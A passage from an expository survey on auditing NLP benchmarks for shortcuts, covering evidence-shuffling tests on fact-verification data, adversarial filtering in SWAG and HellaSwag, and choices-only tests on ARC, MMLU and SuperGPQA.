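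A crude reader might answer "not enough information" when the claim and the evidence are about different subjects and "supported" otherwise, without checking what the evidence states. If the stand-in text is off-topic and the labels are mixed as in the training set, this reader gets every "not enough information" and "supported" item right, for an accuracy of 79.5%. With shuffled evidence its accuracy drops to 24.5%, so its ΔEvi is 0.55. It could get closer to the transformers' results by answering "refuted" when the claim contains a phrase like "did not". If the labels were almost evenly mixed, its ΔEvi would be only about 0.33, and the transformers' results would be much better evidence that they check the claims.

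### Irrelevant evidence and insufficient evidence

It is easier to recognise that a passage is off-topic than to recognise that a relevant passage leaves a claim open. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, measured the difference on SciFact, a set of scientific claims with evidence from research abstracts. They trained DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, several times and changed only the text that accompanied the "not enough information" claims. This text was a fixed placeholder, a random unrelated passage, or a near miss that shares many words with the claim but does not settle it.

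The table shows the F1 score for "not enough information". The score is 1 if the model finds every such item without false positives, and 0 if it finds none.

| Stand-in text in training | Test on placeholders | Test on random passages | Test on near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random passage | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.445 |
| Near miss | 0.725 | 0.676 | 0.675 |

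RoBERTa and SciBERT also scored perfectly on placeholders and zero on near misses in all five training runs of each model. On 54 items that human annotators had confirmed as insufficient, the placeholder-trained DeBERTa labelled 87% of the claims supported and the rest refuted. After training on random passages, it labelled 22% of them insufficient.

Shao's FEVER reader does not behave like the model in the first row, which would have abstained only where the shuffle gave it a placeholder. It could easily be like the model in the second row, which spots unrelated text almost perfectly but does poorly on near misses. A random swap nearly always produces unrelated text, so an auditor can't use it to find out whether the reader also does poorly on near misses.

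Qiu and colleagues repeated the experiment on FEVER only with shallow TF-IDF models, which showed the same fall from 1.000 to 0.000. Thorne and colleagues had already seen a milder version of this effect on FEVER with a neural reader. When given the marked evidence, the reader labelled 88.00% of claims correctly after training with random sentences as stand-ins, and 80.82% after training with sentences from the page closest to the claim. When given sentences from a search system, the reader trained with random sentences did slightly worse than the other, at 50.37% against 52.09%. It tended to mistake related but uninformative text for support or refutation.

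Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, argue that implementation details can produce an audit's conclusion without showing up in the reported numbers. The stand-in text is an example of such a detail, and Shao does not describe how the FEVER audit chose it.

### A swap that keeps the subject

An auditor needs replacement evidence on the same subject that reverses the label to test whether a reader checks claims against evidence. Schuster, Shah and colleagues wrote such evidence by hand in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019). They added a new claim and a new passage to each of 239 FEVER claim-evidence pairs, so that for each claim, one passage supports it and the other refutes it. This is the exclusive-or pattern again, so a reader that sees only the claim or only the passage can do no better than guess.

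BERT, trained on FEVER, got 86.2% of the ordinary supported and refuted claims right but only 58.3% of the new pairs. Part of the explanation is that the wording of FEVER claims helps predict their labels. A BERT model given only the claims reached 61.7% on the three labels, against 33.3% for guessing, and 83% of the training claims containing "did not" are refuted. Some of BERT's errors may also come from a conflict between what it learned from Wikipedia in pretraining and falsehoods in the new passages, such as that Aristotle never visited Athens. Even so, 58.3% is far too low to treat a ΔEvi of 0.68 as a measure of skill at verification, though the narrower verdict that these readers use the evidence still holds.

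### Larger readers could disagree

A reader with more knowledge might not even support the narrow verdict. *ContextClaim* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on FEVER claims without the third label. The model was right 88.70% of the time from the claim alone and 89.34% with a summary of text retrieved from Wikipedia. The prior knowledge of such a reader might well bring its ΔEvi near zero and cause a false alarm.

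If the prompt offers "not enough information" as an answer, the reader's ΔEvi is more likely to be large than small. When Qiu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, SciFact claims with shuffled evidence, it chose that answer almost every time. The permitted answers could therefore determine whether a prompted reader's ΔEvi is tiny or huge.

Larger models are also not reliably better at handling near misses, where the evidence is related but insufficient or ambiguous. *SIN-Bench* (2026) included such cases in its questions about scientific papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 41.7% of them correctly, Gemini 3 Pro 25.0% and GPT-5 20.8%, although the models easily rejected clearly irrelevant evidence. Newer models may do better, but an auditor would have to test that separately, because a high ΔEvi would not reveal it.

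### Reconstructed HotpotQA: a test with little room

HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia paragraph. The original task is to produce the answer, usually a name or short phrase. In Shao's reconstructed version, the reader model instead predicts a label, FULL or CONFLICT, from the question and the retrieved paragraphs. A heuristic assigns that label based on the question type, the answer type and the number of supporting facts.

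Logistic regression had a ΔEvi near zero, as it did on SNLI. This time the stronger readers (BERT, DistilBERT and ELECTRA-small) did too, with values of at most 0.002, or about one item in 600. Shao's rule puts the dataset in the warning category, but Shao does not conclude that the labels are independent of the evidence, because 578 of the 600 test items are FULL and only 22 are CONFLICT.

A reader that always answers FULL gets 96.3% of items right. A reader that saw only the question got 585 of 600 right (97.5%), so adding the evidence could correct at most 15 more answers.

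We can calculate how large ΔEvi could have been. Suppose a perfect reader finds the label in the evidence alone and ignores the question. Shuffling the evidence then shuffles its answers among the items. An answer is still correct if a FULL item receives a FULL answer or a CONFLICT item receives a CONFLICT answer:

Acc_shuf = 0.963² + 0.037² ≈ 0.929

ΔEvi = 1 − Acc_shuf = 2 × 0.963 × 0.037 ≈ 0.071

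So even a perfect reader that relied entirely on the evidence would lose only about seven points. With two equally common labels, it would lose 50. A reader that found half the CONFLICT items and made no other mistakes would lose about 3.5 points, and one that always answered FULL would lose nothing. The transformers may well have learned to answer FULL almost every time, since a model that does so makes only 22 errors. Their ΔEvi would then be near zero whether or not the labels depend on the evidence.

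A stronger reader cannot fix this. It could exceed seven points by reacting to the mismatch itself, for instance by answering CONFLICT whenever the paragraphs do not fit the question. Accuracy would then collapse as it did on FEVER, but we would learn little about how the original labels depend on the evidence.

More balanced data would help. *ProvenAI* (2026) reports 7,405 HotpotQA validation questions. If the heuristic labels them at the same rate, about 270 are CONFLICT, enough for a test with equal numbers of both labels. The auditor would also have to balance the training items, so that training pushes the reader to learn the rarer label.

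Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the separate labels, would at least expose the problem. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) reports it alongside accuracy because the two can differ by up to 20 points when labels are unbalanced. A reader that always answers FULL would have a macro-F1 of 49% on Shao's items, despite an accuracy of 96%. The majority rate matters for removal tests too. *FEVEROUS* (2021), which introduces a successor to FEVER, reports claim-only accuracies of 58% on the new dataset and about 62% on FEVER. The majority rates are 56% and 33%, so claim-only accuracy exceeds the majority rate by 2 points on the new dataset and by about 29 on FEVER.

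Even after balancing, the auditor would have a verdict on the heuristic's labels but not on HotpotQA itself. The heuristic uses the number of supporting facts and does not judge what the paragraphs state, so its labels may not require the paragraphs, even though the original questions could.

### Synthetic HotpotQA and the metadata score

Shao also constructed a synthetic version of HotpotQA to show that a cheaper kind of audit can miss labels that do not depend on the evidence. The cheaper audit uses only metadata, such as the type of question and the type of answer. A simple predictor picks the most common label for each combination of metadata, and the auditor divides its accuracy by that of the full system. Shao calls the result the Metadata Prior Dominance Score:

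MPDS = Acc_meta / Acc_full

An MPDS near 1 means the metadata alone do as well as the full system. Synthetic HotpotQA had an MPDS of 0.643, which looks moderately reassuring, but its ΔEvi was exactly 0.

Part of the trouble is that MPDS ignores chance. If c is the accuracy from always choosing the most common label, the corrected score is

MPDS₊ = (Acc_meta − c) / (Acc_full − c)

For synthetic HotpotQA this comes to 0.03. The two scores imply that c was about 63% of the full system's accuracy, so the metadata predictor did barely better than choosing the most common label every time. The full system did considerably better, and its score did not depend on which evidence it received. Most of its advantage must have come from some pattern in the question that the metadata features missed. Low predictability from metadata therefore does not prove that items need their evidence. Shao found no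 natural benchmark with this combination, so the example shows that it can happen but not how often.

The corrected score is overly sensitive to individual answers when one label dominates. On the reconstructed HotpotQA, a system with 97.5% accuracy would get only seven more items right than always guessing the majority label, so one more correct answer from the metadata predictor would change MPDS₊ by 0.14.

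An auditor who finds that metadata predict the labels might try to repair the dataset by deleting the most predictable items. When Shao removed the largest high-risk group from synthetic HotpotQA, the gap under distribution shift (the loss of accuracy when the answer types in the test differ from those in training) widened. Shao argues that deletion is not enough once the shortcut is part of the labelling procedure. Shao does not report the size of the change, and one artificial dataset is weak evidence for a general rule. The explanation is still plausible for any benchmark with heuristic labels, because the labels on the remaining items come from the same heuristic.

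## SWAG and HellaSwag: datasets filtered with one model and solved by the next

Shao deleted items from a finished dataset, but builders can also run a reader while assembling one and discard the items it answers too easily. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method for this, adversarial filtering, and a dataset of 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. Each question gives a caption and the opening words of the next caption, and the reader picks one of four endings. In one question, a woman sits down at a piano on a stage. In the right ending, she sets her fingers on the keys, and in a wrong one, she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll.

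Most of the right endings are the videos' real captions. Zellers and colleagues did not want to rely on paid workers for the wrong endings, because workers' writing habits had given away many SNLI labels. Instead, they used a language model to write 1,023 candidate endings for each question. Machine-written text also has telltale patterns, which the filter was meant to remove.

### How adversarial filtering works

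The procedure is a loop:

1. Give each question nine of its 1,023 candidates as provisional wrong endings.
2. Split the questions at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing. On the training part, train a model, called the discriminator, to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In the test part, look for wrong endings that the discriminator scores below the real one. Replace two of these easy endings per question with unused candidates that get a higher score.
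4. Make a new random split and repeat until the discriminator's accuracy stops falling.

Crowd workers then check the surviving endings and remove any that are gibberish or as good as the real one.

Zellers and colleagues built SWAG's discriminator from four small models, chosen because they pick up little besides style. The first used the lengths of the context and the ending, and how predictable each was to a language model. The second averaged the word vectors of the second sentence. The third, a small convolutional network, used runs of two to five words. The fourth received only the 100 most common words and the parts of speech of the rest.

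The combined discriminator's accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. It dropped substantially only after the filter included the other three models as well as the length-and-predictability model.

Zellers and colleagues took the near-chance accuracy as evidence that style no longer gave the answer away. As in a removal test, they reasoned from what the models could still exploit. The models mostly used the second sentence and were unlikely to capture what the events meant, so anything they could exploit was probably style, and by the end they could exploit almost nothing. FastText, another simple reader, also scored near chance. It got 29.0% on SWAG, where guessing gives 25%, although it had correctly labelled 67.0% of SNLI's items from the hypotheses alone. With the full question, the best model of the time reached 59.2% on SWAG, and a majority vote of five people reached 88%.

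In the same paper, however, a network that used ELMo, a set of word representations from a pretrained language model, got about 43% of the questions right from the endings alone. The dataset was therefore clean for the four stylistic models but not for a somewhat stronger reader that already existed. Zellers and colleagues acknowledged that subtle artifacts probably remained.

### What BERT did to SWAG

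BERT appeared later in 2018 and soon came close to human accuracy on SWAG. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) investigated how by training and testing BERT on damaged versions of the questions. BERT scored 86.7% on the intact questions and 74.8% without the context, so it kept about four fifths of its advantage over guessing. Shuffling the words within each ending but keeping the context lowered its score by less than ten points. With no context and shuffled endings, it still scored 60.4%, slightly more than the best earlier model scored on the intact questions.

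BERT overtook that earlier model after training on 64 questions, but needed more than 16,000 to approach human accuracy. Zellers and colleagues concluded that BERT was mostly learning this dataset's stylistic patterns.

Style may not account for all of the 74.8%. In one wrong SWAG ending, a cook stirs dough into a kite, which a reader can reject without seeing the context. The builders knew that some endings were absurd on their own and left them in because they were filtering only for style. Absurdity is a weaker explanation for the score on shuffled endings, although "dough" and "kite" appearing together is still a hint when the words are out of order.

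Zellers and colleagues repeated the filtering with BERT-Large, the bigger version of BERT, as the discriminator. On endings from SWAG's original language model, its accuracy levelled off at about 75%, well above chance, however many easy endings they replaced. When the endings came from GPT, OpenAI's first model of that name, fine-tuned on similar text, accuracy fell below 30%.

A filter can only exchange one candidate for another, so it cannot remove the marks of the model that wrote the candidates if nearly all of them carry some mark. SWAG's endings had these marks from the start, but the four stylistic models were too weak to detect them, so the near-chance accuracy in 2018 wrongly indicated that the dataset was clean.

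### Rebuilding the dataset with a stronger filter

HellaSwag has the same format as SWAG, but GPT generated the wrong endings and BERT-Large was the discriminator. Zellers and colleagues kept the captions of online videos, dropped those of films and added passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. They tried WikiHow endings of one, two and three sentences, and filtering reduced BERT's accuracy to about 35%, 40% and 50% respectively. Longer endings give both models and people more chances to detect a mistake, so they chose two sentences as a compromise.

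After filtering, BERT's accuracy on the video questions was near chance, at 25.5%, but people could pick the real ending only 60% of the time because many of the generated endings were reasonable. Several rounds of human checking replaced those endings and raised human accuracy to 94%. BERT's accuracy also rose, to 51.7% on these questions in the final test set. Some of that rise is legitimate, since no reader can reliably reject an ending that is as good as the real one. But the human check also removed endings that BERT could not detect, so the near-chance result does not apply to the finished dataset.

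The resulting dataset had 70,000 questions, on which people scored 95.6% and BERT-Large scored 47.3%. Zellers and colleagues extrapolated from then-current models and estimated that reaching human-level accuracy would take a billion GPU-hours of pretraining, or more than 100,000 years on one GPU, unless algorithms or hardware improved.

In another experiment, which was a better guide to what followed, they built versions of the WikiHow questions with weaker filters and tested BERT-Large on each. SWAG's stylistic filter barely lowered its accuracy. When the filter was BERT-Base, which has a third as many parameters, BERT-Large scored 63%, compared with 41.1% on questions filtered with BERT-Large itself, before any human checking. BERT-Large thus scored about 22 points higher when the filter was one size smaller. Zellers and colleagues emphasised that 63% was still far from solving the task.

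### Later models with and without the context

In *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) tested six language models of increasing size on HellaSwag, the largest being DeepMind's Gopher. None had been trained on the benchmark. For each ending, the researchers averaged the log probabilities the model gave to its tokens (words or pieces of words), and they counted the ending with the highest average as the model's answer. The removal test repeated this calculation without the context.

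| Parameters | Endings only | With context | Gain from context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 25.8% | 28.0% | 2.2 points |
| 117 million | 29.2% | 33.5% | 4.3 points |
| 417 million | 35.6% | 44.1% | 8.5 points |
| 1.4 billion | 43.2% | 56.7% | 13.5 points |
| 7.1 billion | 50.4% | 69.5% | 19.1 points |
| 280 billion (Gopher) | 57.0% | 79.1% | 22.1 points |

An auditor using the smallest model would have passed HellaSwag as clean, but the same auditor using Gopher would have reported a large shortcut. If we assume, as in the SNLI arithmetic, that a model either identifies the answer from the endings alone or guesses at random, the smallest model identifies about 1% of the answers this way and Gopher about 43%.

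The larger models also gained more from the context, so their higher scores do not come from the shortcut alone. But each model with at least 417 million parameters kept between 55% and 59% of its advantage over chance when the context was removed. Li, Kuncoro and colleagues therefore recommend judging commonsense by the difference between a model's scores with and without the context, which makes Gopher's 79.1% much less impressive.

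Memorisation is another possible explanation, because WikiHow's articles are public and contain the right endings. But Gopher's developers removed training documents that overlapped heavily with the benchmarks, so memorisation probably doesn't account for much of the 57%. More probably, a better language model is better at distinguishing natural English from the clumsy sentences generated by GPT, a 2018 model.

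### HellaSwag in 2025 and 2026

In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) tested ten newer models on all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's validation set, which most researchers use because the test answers are not public. Eight of the models had one to two billion parameters and two had 32 billion. On average, 68% of a model's answers stayed the same when the context was removed. This is weaker evidence against the benchmark than it seems, because it includes questions that a model got wrong both times (26% of all questions for Llama 3.2 1B). The stronger evidence is that all ten models answered the same 18% of questions correctly without the context, which ten independent guessers would almost never do.

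The scoring method also changed the result. Without the context, OLMo 2 32B got about 65% right when Chizhov and colleagues compared the probabilities of the endings, but only about 50% when they showed it all four endings and asked it to choose one by number. Qwen 2.5 32B did better with the second method, getting about 70% right instead of about 62%. An auditor using the same model could therefore find a much larger or smaller shortcut depending on the method.

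Chizhov and colleagues also had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash check every question for faults. It found grammatical errors or typos among the wrong endings of 68.6% of the questions, but in only 24.1% of the right endings. It also marked 85.1% of the questions as having at least one wrong ending that made no sense in itself, such as a recommendation for car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". The 85.1% figure is shaky, because two human annotators who checked a sample of 100 questions agreed with each other on this criterion only 40% of the time. The evidence of bad grammar is firmer, because they agreed on grammar in the wrong endings 73% of the time.

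HellaSwag has little room left to measure improvement in the strongest models. Qwen 2.5 32B, far from the strongest model of 2026, already scored 92% with the context, close to the human 95.6%. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in 29 of 60 language benchmarks, which could no longer reliably separate the top models. SWAG reached that point much sooner, since BERT took only months to come within two points of human accuracy.

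Researchers still use HellaSwag to compare smaller or experimental models. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) uses it to compare network designs, and *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) includes it among 26 benchmarks. Chizhov and colleagues accept that it can be a useful engineering signal alongside other tests, but they don't accept that the model with the highest score has the most common sense. A new design could gain a point or two just by getting better at spotting clumsy sentences. Running the benchmark once more without the context, and reporting that score too, would show whether this had happened.

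### What a filter certifies

When a discriminator's accuracy is near chance after filtering, it and similarly trained models of the same kind can extract little information about which ending is real. A stronger family of models may still extract more, so filtering shows only that the dataset resists models like the one used to filter it.

Even the same network can be a stronger reader after more training. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) studied AFLite in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*. AFLite needs less computation than the earlier filter, and it deletes existing items, so it doesn't need new endings. It takes a pretrained model's internal representation of each item and trains many simple linear classifiers on random parts of the data. It then deletes the items whose labels they predict most reliably, and repeats. Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI using representations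 from RoBERTa, then trained all of RoBERTa on only the remaining hypotheses. It scored 48.5%, far below the 72.0% it reached on the original data but well above the third that guessing would give if the labels stayed balanced.

A stronger reader model does not always find a shortcut in a filtered dataset. WinoGrande, also filtered with AFLite, asks which of two things in a sentence a later phrase refers to. When Li, Kuncoro and colleagues removed the first part of the sentence, all six models scored between 48.5% and 52.4%, where guessing gives 50%. Chizhov and colleagues got 49.8% from the newer Gemma 3 12B. The format may explain this more than the filter does, because both options are words from the sentence itself and there is no machine-written ending for a model to recognise.

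### Whether filtering against one model is fair

A filter built on BERT removes questions that are easy for BERT, which puts BERT and its relatives at a disadvantage in later rankings. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that this rewards models for being different without being better. A new model can rank higher by making different mistakes from the filter model, because the questions that would expose those mistakes have been removed. Filtering can also remove every question that tests a skill the task requires, if the filter model already has that skill.

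Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used each of 18 models in turn to filter the evaluation items of four datasets, including SNLI, and then ranked all 18 on the remaining items. Models typically dropped several places on data filtered with themselves, except for the weakest, which could drop no further. The order of the other models also changed with the filter. Stronger filters left more of the items on which human annotators disagreed, so the rankings depended increasingly on questions with debatable answers.

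The reply is that a strong filter makes the test harder for every model, not just the one used as the filter. BERT-Large was HellaSwag's filter and still had the highest score of the eight models that Zellers and colleagues tested. RoBERTa likewise came first on the version of SNLI that Le Bras and colleagues had filtered with RoBERTa. These results are compatible with those of Phang and colleagues, because BERT-Large led GPT, the best model with a different design, by almost six points on HellaSwag. The filter could have lowered BERT-Large's score by a few points and still left it first. Among 18 models with similar scores, the same loss lowers a model's rank by several places. Phang and colleagues add that some changes in ranking are inevitable on very hard items. After they filtered MNLI with the strongest model, no model scored above 45%, and small differences decided the order.

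They recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the filter model to measure the dataset's difficulty. Filtering with several different models could spread the disadvantage among them, but it would not fix debatable answers. Human checking helps more with those: people scored 95.6% on HellaSwag after several rounds of checking, whereas human accuracy on SNLI fell from 88.1% to 77.8% after AFLite filtering with RoBERTa.

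The objection holds for rankings that include the filter model or its close relatives, and a benchmark's builders should at least mark those scores. It matters less for HellaSwag today, because the language models that researchers now compare on it are only distantly related to BERT. The larger problem is how many answers these models can get from the endings alone.

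## Multiple-choice exams answered without the question

An auditor can run a choices-only test, like the endings-only runs on HellaSwag, on any multiple-choice benchmark. Clumsy machine-written endings probably explain much of the models' success in those runs. Exam questions that people wrote for students don't have that weakness, so it is less obvious how a model could answer them from the choices alone.

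Two benchmarks of this kind are ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, and MMLU, which covers 57 subjects such as maths, history and logic. One ARC item has the options oil, coal, trees and aluminium. A reader given only these options is not told what question the right one answers.

### Four models in 2024

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, ran the test on ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag with four open models: Phi-2, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and LLaMA-2 70B. They did not train the models on the benchmarks. Each prompt contained 5 to 25 solved examples, each with four options and the letter of the right one, followed by the options of the test item.

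They compared the scores with a majority baseline, the accuracy of always choosing the letter that is most often right. This guards against a mistake specific to multiple choice, because some models favour a certain position whatever the options contain. Suppose a model picks position j with frequency q_j, and the right answer is there in a share g_j of the items. If the model ignores the content, its expected accuracy is

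q₁g₁ + q₂g₂ + q₃g₃ + q₄g₄

If a model chooses letters without regard to the content, its expected score is a weighted average of the shares of items for which each of the four letters is correct. That score cannot exceed the largest share, which is the majority baseline. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, found an extreme case in a Ukrainian exam for judges. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without the questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. But it chose A for 92% of the items, and A was correct for 29.0%. Choosing letters at the same rates without regard to the content would have scored 28.7%.

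Balepur and colleagues found that accuracy exceeded the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 33 percentage points. The largest gain was on HellaSwag, where LLaMA-2 70B scored 58.5%. Larger models tended to score higher, including within the LLaMA-2 family, where accuracy rose from the 7-billion-parameter version to the 13-billion and 70-billion versions.

Unlike the larger models, T5-Large, a small, older pretrained model, scored close to the majority baseline on ARC after training on the options alone. Trained the same way on HellaSwag, it scored 72.1%, well above the prompted LLaMA-2. An auditor who used only T5 would have found a shortcut in HellaSwag but not in ARC. Balepur and colleagues infer that the larger models' success on ARC comes from knowledge they acquired in pretraining, not from statistical patterns in the dataset. That is plausible,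 but ARC has far fewer training questions than HellaSwag, so T5 may have had too few to learn a pattern that exists.

They also tested three explanations for the models' success. The first was memorisation. They kept the question and removed everything that distinguished the options, by listing the right answer four times, leaving the options blank or omitting them. Only a model that remembered the letter of the right answer could do well. The models beat the majority baseline only once, by a small margin. The test would not detect memorisation by a model that had seen the items with their options in a different order.

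Next, they checked whether the models simply recognised right answers in isolation, by showing one option at a time without the question and asking whether it was correct. To make the results comparable with a four-way choice, they gave a model 1/k points if it accepted k options including the right one, nothing if it accepted only wrong ones, and 0.25 if it rejected all four. On ARC and MMLU, these scores were lower than the accuracy with all four options visible, so the models gained something by comparing options. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with one ending at a time, as one would expect if many wrong endings are recognisable on their own.

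The third explanation was that the models infer the question from the options. Balepur and colleagues asked each model to write a question that fitted the options, then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this gave about the same accuracy as the plain choices-only prompt. Replacing the model's question with a random one from the test set lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 cases, so the invented questions were helping. The researchers then read some of LLaMA-2's questions on ARC. In the 43 cases where the model had chosen the right answer and its question was answerable, 42% of the questions had the same meaning as the original, compared with none when the model chose a wrong answer.

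An inferred question seems to help only if it is close to the real one. In another sample of 100 inferred questions, 57 were answerable but different from the original. A human who answered those scored 29.3%, which on so few questions can't be distinguished from the 25% expected from guessing. Balepur and colleagues conclude that question inference explains part of the choices-only accuracy and that shortcuts may explain the rest.

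### Twelve reasoning models in 2025

Newer models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which might make them better at exploiting the options. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and the harder SuperGPQA. Each model answered with and without the question, and with and without reasoning.

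All the models scored well above chance without the question. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, more than twice the rate expected from guessing. Reasoning raised choices-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. With the question present, it raised accuracy in 25 combinations according to the paper's results section, but 27 according to its introduction. The 25 is probably the safer figure, because the results section describes those gains as significant.

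More reasoning did little to help models answer without the question. When Balepur and colleagues raised GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort from low to high, its reasoning became longer but its choices-only accuracy rose only slightly. On 400 items from the judges' exam, Ovcharov found that asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 73.8% to 80.5% with the question. Without the question, accuracy went from 34.3% to 38.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

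The wording of the task had effects of a similar size. Reasoning raised GPT-5 Mini's choices-only accuracy on ARC from 46.4% to 52.9%, but adding "I don't know" as a fifth option lowered it to 48.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 41.3% instead of 48.4% with a standard prompt from an evaluation library. Balepur and colleagues attribute such drops mainly to models declining to answer, which their own prompt discouraged by permitting "any strategy necessary". All these scores are far above 25%, so the verdict of the removal test stays the same, but the estimate of how many items a model can answer without the question changes.

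### SuperGPQA: the question matters once the model can reason

On SuperGPQA, the verdict depended on whether the same model could reason before answering. *SuperGPQA* (2025) describes 26,529 graduate-level questions from 285 subfields, with an average of 9.67 options each, so guessing gets only about 10% right. Without reasoning, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about the same with or without the question. An audit of only these results would conclude that the questions contribute almost nothing and that the scores came from a shortcut in the options. With reasoning, all three models did noticeably better when they saw the question.

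The evidence here is the gap between a model's scores with and without the question, and a weak reader distorts this gap just as it distorted ΔEvi on SNLI. A graduate engineering question may take several steps of calculation, which a model that has to answer immediately may be unable to carry out. It then picks whichever option looks most plausible, as it does when the question is missing, so the two scores are similar. A model that can write down intermediate steps is given the same information in the question but can use much more of it.

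Even for the model without reasoning, equal scores with and without the question would not prove that the question made no difference. A model could get 30% right both times on largely different items, which only an item-by-item comparison would reveal. The larger gap also does not rule out a shortcut in SuperGPQA, since reasoning models still score above chance from its options alone.

### When success without the question is a false alarm

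A strong reader can do well in a choices-only test by using the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure. Given only the choices oil, coal, trees and aluminium, one model identified trees as the only renewable resource, inferred that the question was "Which of the following is a renewable resource?" and chose trees. This takes the same knowledge as the original item, and a model without that knowledge would probably fail with or without the question, so it would be wrong to report a shortcut here.

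Weak readers rarely cause this kind of false alarm. If a word-count classifier beats chance on the options alone, it must have found a pattern in the words, because it cannot reconstruct the question. The same result from GPT-5 has at least two explanations, since GPT-5 could have found such a pattern or reconstructed the question.

To tell them apart, Balepur and colleagues classified 180 reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer, from three models on ARC. They found that the models used five strategies, which were recalling facts about the options, ruling out options that stated something false, looking for properties that options shared, guessing the question, and relying on shallow cues. One model, for example, chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Balepur and colleagues regard only the shallow cues as clearly problematic. On ARC, traces with a shallow cue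 had about half the odds of ending in the right answer, after allowing for the other strategies. On MMLU, no strategy reliably predicted success or failure.

Guessing a question did not predict success either, but guessing the right one was closely associated with it. Among the ARC traces that contained a guessed question, the guess matched the original in 83% of successes and 9% of failures. On MMLU the figures were 77% and 13%. None of the guesses repeated the original word for word, which makes memorisation less likely but does not rule it out.

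A shallow strategy can look much like a legitimate one. Another ARC item asks which object best demonstrates an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine without seeing the question because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. Balepur and colleagues count this as shallow, although it is much like noticing that trees are the only renewable resource. The difference is that the first question asks about renewability, while this one has nothing to do with kitchens. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also correct but is found in a kitchen, the model chose the glass bottle instead. This is only one item, but such an edit tests for a shortcut more directly than a choices-only score does.

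### The case for calling the item flawed anyway

On a stricter view, an item is flawed if a model can answer it from the options alone, by any method. Ovcharov argues that a right answer is evidence of competence only to the extent that the model needed the question. One item in the judges' exam asks what a person under 14 may do independently. The right option is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one replaces "minor" with "various". Someone who knows the Ukrainian civil code can recognise the first phrase as law and the second as an invention without seeing the question. In that case the item tests recognition of legal wording, although the exam is meant to test legal reasoning.

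Such recognition can raise a model's score considerably. Ovcharov removed the items that Claude Haiku 4.5 had answered most reliably from the options alone. Without the question, Haiku then scored only 20.4% on the remaining 8,128 items, while GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5%. GPT-5.6's preference for certain answer positions would produce a score of only 25.0%, the same as guessing. A check for memorisation found no sign that it explained the success of two other strong models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

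*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) also treats answering without the question as a shortcut, and notes that other researchers have proposed free-form answers because of it, with a judge comparing each answer to a reference. Exam writers can instead keep multiple choice and make the options useless on their own. In the four-option part of LEXam, a benchmark of Swiss law exams, the options, such as "i and iii", refer to statements in the question. GPT-5.6 scored 22.8% there without the question, no better than guessing.

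The strict view is convincing about what a single right answer proves. If a model could have chosen the same option without the question, its answer is poor evidence that it understood the question, even if it used real legal knowledge. This is a weaker reason for discarding the item, because a benchmark that claims to measure knowledge of science or law still measures it when a model recognises the true statement or works out the missing question. However, if the benchmark claims to measure how well a model applies the law to a particular case, answers reached in these ways do not measure that.

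Balepur and colleagues also examined traces for the same ARC and MMLU items with the question restored. The models still recalled facts and eliminated options, but shallow cues usually appeared only as a check after they had solved the problem. The options alone therefore probably add little to a model's score on questions it can solve, but may supply most of its score on questions beyond its ability, as seems to have happened on SuperGPQA without reasoning.

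### What reasoning traces can and cannot prove

A model's written reasoning may not describe how it reached its answer, so Balepur and colleagues checked the reasoning in three ways. First, they compared answers given with and without reasoning, and models kept the same answer far more often than expected by chance. Second, GPT-5 could identify the chosen option from the reasoning more than 90% of the time. Third, they tampered with 42 ARC items, for example by listing the right answer twice or replacing an option with "banana". The three models they tested always changed their answer or mentioned the oddity.

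These checks show that the traces fit the answers and do not omit blatant cues, but they cannot show that the reasoning produced the answers. A model that guessed an answer and then made up a justification would pass the first two checks. The third check used obvious changes, but a slight difference in the length or tone of the options could affect a model's answer without appearing in its trace. GPT-5 also could not tell from the traces which answers were right, so an auditor cannot expect sound and unsound reasoning to look obviously different.

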